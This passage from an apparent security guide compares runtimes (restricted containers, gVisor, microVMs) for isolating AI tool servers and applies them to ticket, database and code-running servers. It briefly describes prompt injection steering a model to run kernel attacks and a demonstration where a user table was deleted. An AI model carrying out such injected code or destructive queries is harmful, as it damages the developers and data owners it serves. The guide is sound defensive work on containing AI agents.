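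The coalition also recommends trusted execution environments, processor features that protect a program from the machine's operator. These suit a remote server that handles other companies' secrets, but not a local server, because the developer owns the machine and needs protection from the server. They also don't fix flaws in the server's code.

### Choosing a runtime for three servers

The choice depends on who controls the code, how sensitive the data is and what access the job requires.

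| Code | Data | Access needed | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and pinned | Ordinary project files | One folder, one service | Restricted container, or an operating system sandbox that blocks the home folder |
| Reviewed and pinned | Customer or production data | One database or service | Restricted container near the data, with a narrow account |
| Unreviewed | Public or invented data | One folder, one service | gVisor or a microVM, with an outbound allowlist |
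| Unreviewed | Private data | Any | None until someone has reviewed the code |
| Written by a model during the session | A copy of the project | Compilers, tests, perhaps packages | A new microVM for each session |
| Any | Any | Control of Docker or administrator rights | A separate virtual machine with its own Docker |

The next table applies this to three servers: the example server, one that answers staff questions from a customer database, and one that runs whatever code a model writes. The first two run reviewed code at a fixed version.

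| | Ticket server | Database server | Code-running server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Restricted container | Restricted container | MicroVM, deleted after the session |
| Location | Laptop | Central, near the database | Central, or a microVM on the laptop |
| Files | One project, read-only | None from the host | A copy of one project |
| Credential | Placeholder; the proxy holds the token | Account that can only read selected tables | None |
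| Network | One type of request to the tracker | One database address and port | None, or an internal package store |
| Remaining risk | Source code in a ticket | Customer data in the model's answers | Harmful code in the results |

A container is enough for the ticket server because its developer controls the code and few outsiders can influence the process directly. A microVM's extra protection is hardly worth the overhead here, but it would be worth it if the same server came from an unknown author.

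For the database server, limiting the account's rights matters more than the choice of runtime, as Ma and colleagues' demonstration showed when a user table was deleted. If a few fixed queries cover the work, the server should expose only those. The Coalition for Secure AI also prefers prepared statements to a tool that accepts any SQL. Hosting the server centrally keeps the database password off laptops, and the database needs to accept connections from only one machine. Each user still needs a separate identity so one employee can't use the server to read another department's records.

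The code-running server needs the strongest boundary even if its own code is flawless, because each request can bring in a new program. That program could be an attack on the kernel, supplied by a prompt injection. Anthropic's web chat, for example, runs Claude's code in a gVisor container that lasts for one session. Deleting the runtime afterwards removes anything an attacker installed in it, but the developer still has to review the files it returns.
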